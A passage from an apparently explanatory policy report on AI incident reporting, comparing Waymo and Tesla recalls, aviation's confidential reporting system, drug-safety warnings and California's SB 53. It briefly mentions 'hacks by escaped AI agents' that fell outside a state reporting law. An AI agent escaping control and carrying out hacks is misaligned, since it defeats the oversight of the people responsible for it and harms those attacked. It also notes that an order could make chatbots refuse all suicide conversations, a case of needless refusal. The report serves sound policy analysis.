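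The update did not fully work. The violation of 1 December happened two weeks after Waymo finished installing it, and the Austin district had already complained that cars were still passing buses after earlier changes. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations independently of Waymo, and few AI products have a check of this kind.

The crash reports contributed little to this case, because the crash rules did not require Waymo to report a car that illegally passed a bus without hitting anyone. The warnings came from a bystander's video and a school district, but they reached an agency that could investigate, demand answers and require the company to fix the problem.

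The same agency was much slower with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, the earliest in January 2018. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began and almost six years after the first crash. The company disagreed with the agency's findings but sent out an update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the update was good enough, because some updated cars had crashed. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it.

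The power to order a recall therefore does not guarantee a quick fix. Waymo's cars had broken a clear rule on camera, with no driver to blame, while Tesla could argue that drivers had misused its system despite warnings to pay attention. Many AI cases look more like Tesla's. A chatbot's maker can point to its terms of service, as OpenAI has done in the Raine lawsuit, and a regulator then has to show that the design made the misuse likely.

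### Narrow duties and a wider voluntary channel

Gailmard and colleagues looked at 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, including those for drugs, aircraft and cars. They would require AI developers to report only severe events and let users and companies that build on the models report everything else voluntarily. The FDA's system for medical devices already works this way. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals have to report certain events, while patients and doctors may report them voluntarily.

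A narrow duty can expand as the agency learns. California has amended its data breach law several times to cover more kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data. Gailmard and colleagues suggest regular reviews or expiry dates for the same purpose, and they want legislators to let agencies update the list of reportable events. SB 53 does part of this by requiring a state department to recommend each year whether to change which models and developers the law covers. But the definitions the department must review do not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the hacks.

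They would also send reports to existing agencies where possible. This avoids the problem with SB 53, where the office that receives the report has no power over the product.

A body that cannot order changes can still be useful if it tells the right people about a problem. In a pilot that began in 2022, America's cybersecurity agency warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. According to Gailmard and colleagues, this led them to repair more than three million weaknesses, though some would presumably have repaired theirs anyway. These organisations were protecting themselves from attack, whereas an AI company may have less reason to act on a warning when the harm falls on somebody else.

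### Would companies be less candid?

A company that has to report its failures may write less down, or investigate less, because lawyers can use the record against it. Aviation has dealt with this problem the longest. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

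The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. It removes names before sharing reports. The FAA waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, except for crimes and accidents. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

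This suggests that protection makes people more willing to admit mistakes, although an increase in reports does not prove that it made flying safer. The FAA kept its other powers. Pilots and air traffic controllers must still report near collisions in the air through a separate system, and airlines have their own reporting duties.

The case for protecting individuals is stronger than for protecting companies. Servier concealed Mediator's effect on appetite for decades, and a promise of immunity might only have made that less risky. Doctors worry about lawsuits, but the surveys García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed suggest this is one of their less common reasons for not reporting. A law could protect the engineer who reports a failure and the report itself, while leaving the company liable for the harm. The European Commission has taken a small step in this direction by clarifying that a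 report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The anonymity of aviation reports would be harder to copy in AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies make the most powerful AI models, so readers could often guess which company a report described.

### Would agencies drown in weak reports?

Broad reporting duties bring in many reports of little value, as the European rule on non-serious drug reactions seems to have done in Germany. Curl's founder struggled to keep up even with good reports, and a state emergency office with no chatbot specialists would probably cope worse.

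But a narrow duty to report can miss important warnings. California's law did not cover the first hacks by escaped AI agents, and the crash rules did not cover cars passing school buses. The Austin school district filled the gap on school buses because it had cameras and somebody willing to count the incidents. This supports adding a wide voluntary channel alongside the narrow duty, provided that the agency has to look through what comes in. It could search the reports for patterns, as drug regulators do, and read in full only those that describe death, serious injury or a loss of control.

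### The danger of a hasty fix

Regulators can also do harm by acting too fast. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people, and the warnings may have led some of them to go without treatment. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) studied 11 American health plans and found that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% after the warnings, relative to the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a rough measure of suicide attempts, rose by 22%. The number of suicides did not change significantly, and other researchers have disputed whether poisonings were a good measure of attempts.

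An order to an AI company could go wrong in a similar way, for example if it made chatbots refuse all conversations about suicide.

Europe's AI Office has to work more slowly than that. Before it orders a change, it must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering. It can also make a company's own proposal binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks its commitment or the facts change. National authorities have only seven days to take measures after an incident report. Anthropic took longer than that just to find and confirm the bug in Claude Code, even with full access to its own software. Within seven days, an authority could sensibly require a warning, a temporary restriction or a return to an earlier version, all of which are easy to reverse.

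A permanent fix should come with a date for checking whether it worked. NHTSA went back to examine Tesla's Autopilot remedy after closing its original investigation, but SB 53 does not require anyone to check a fix.
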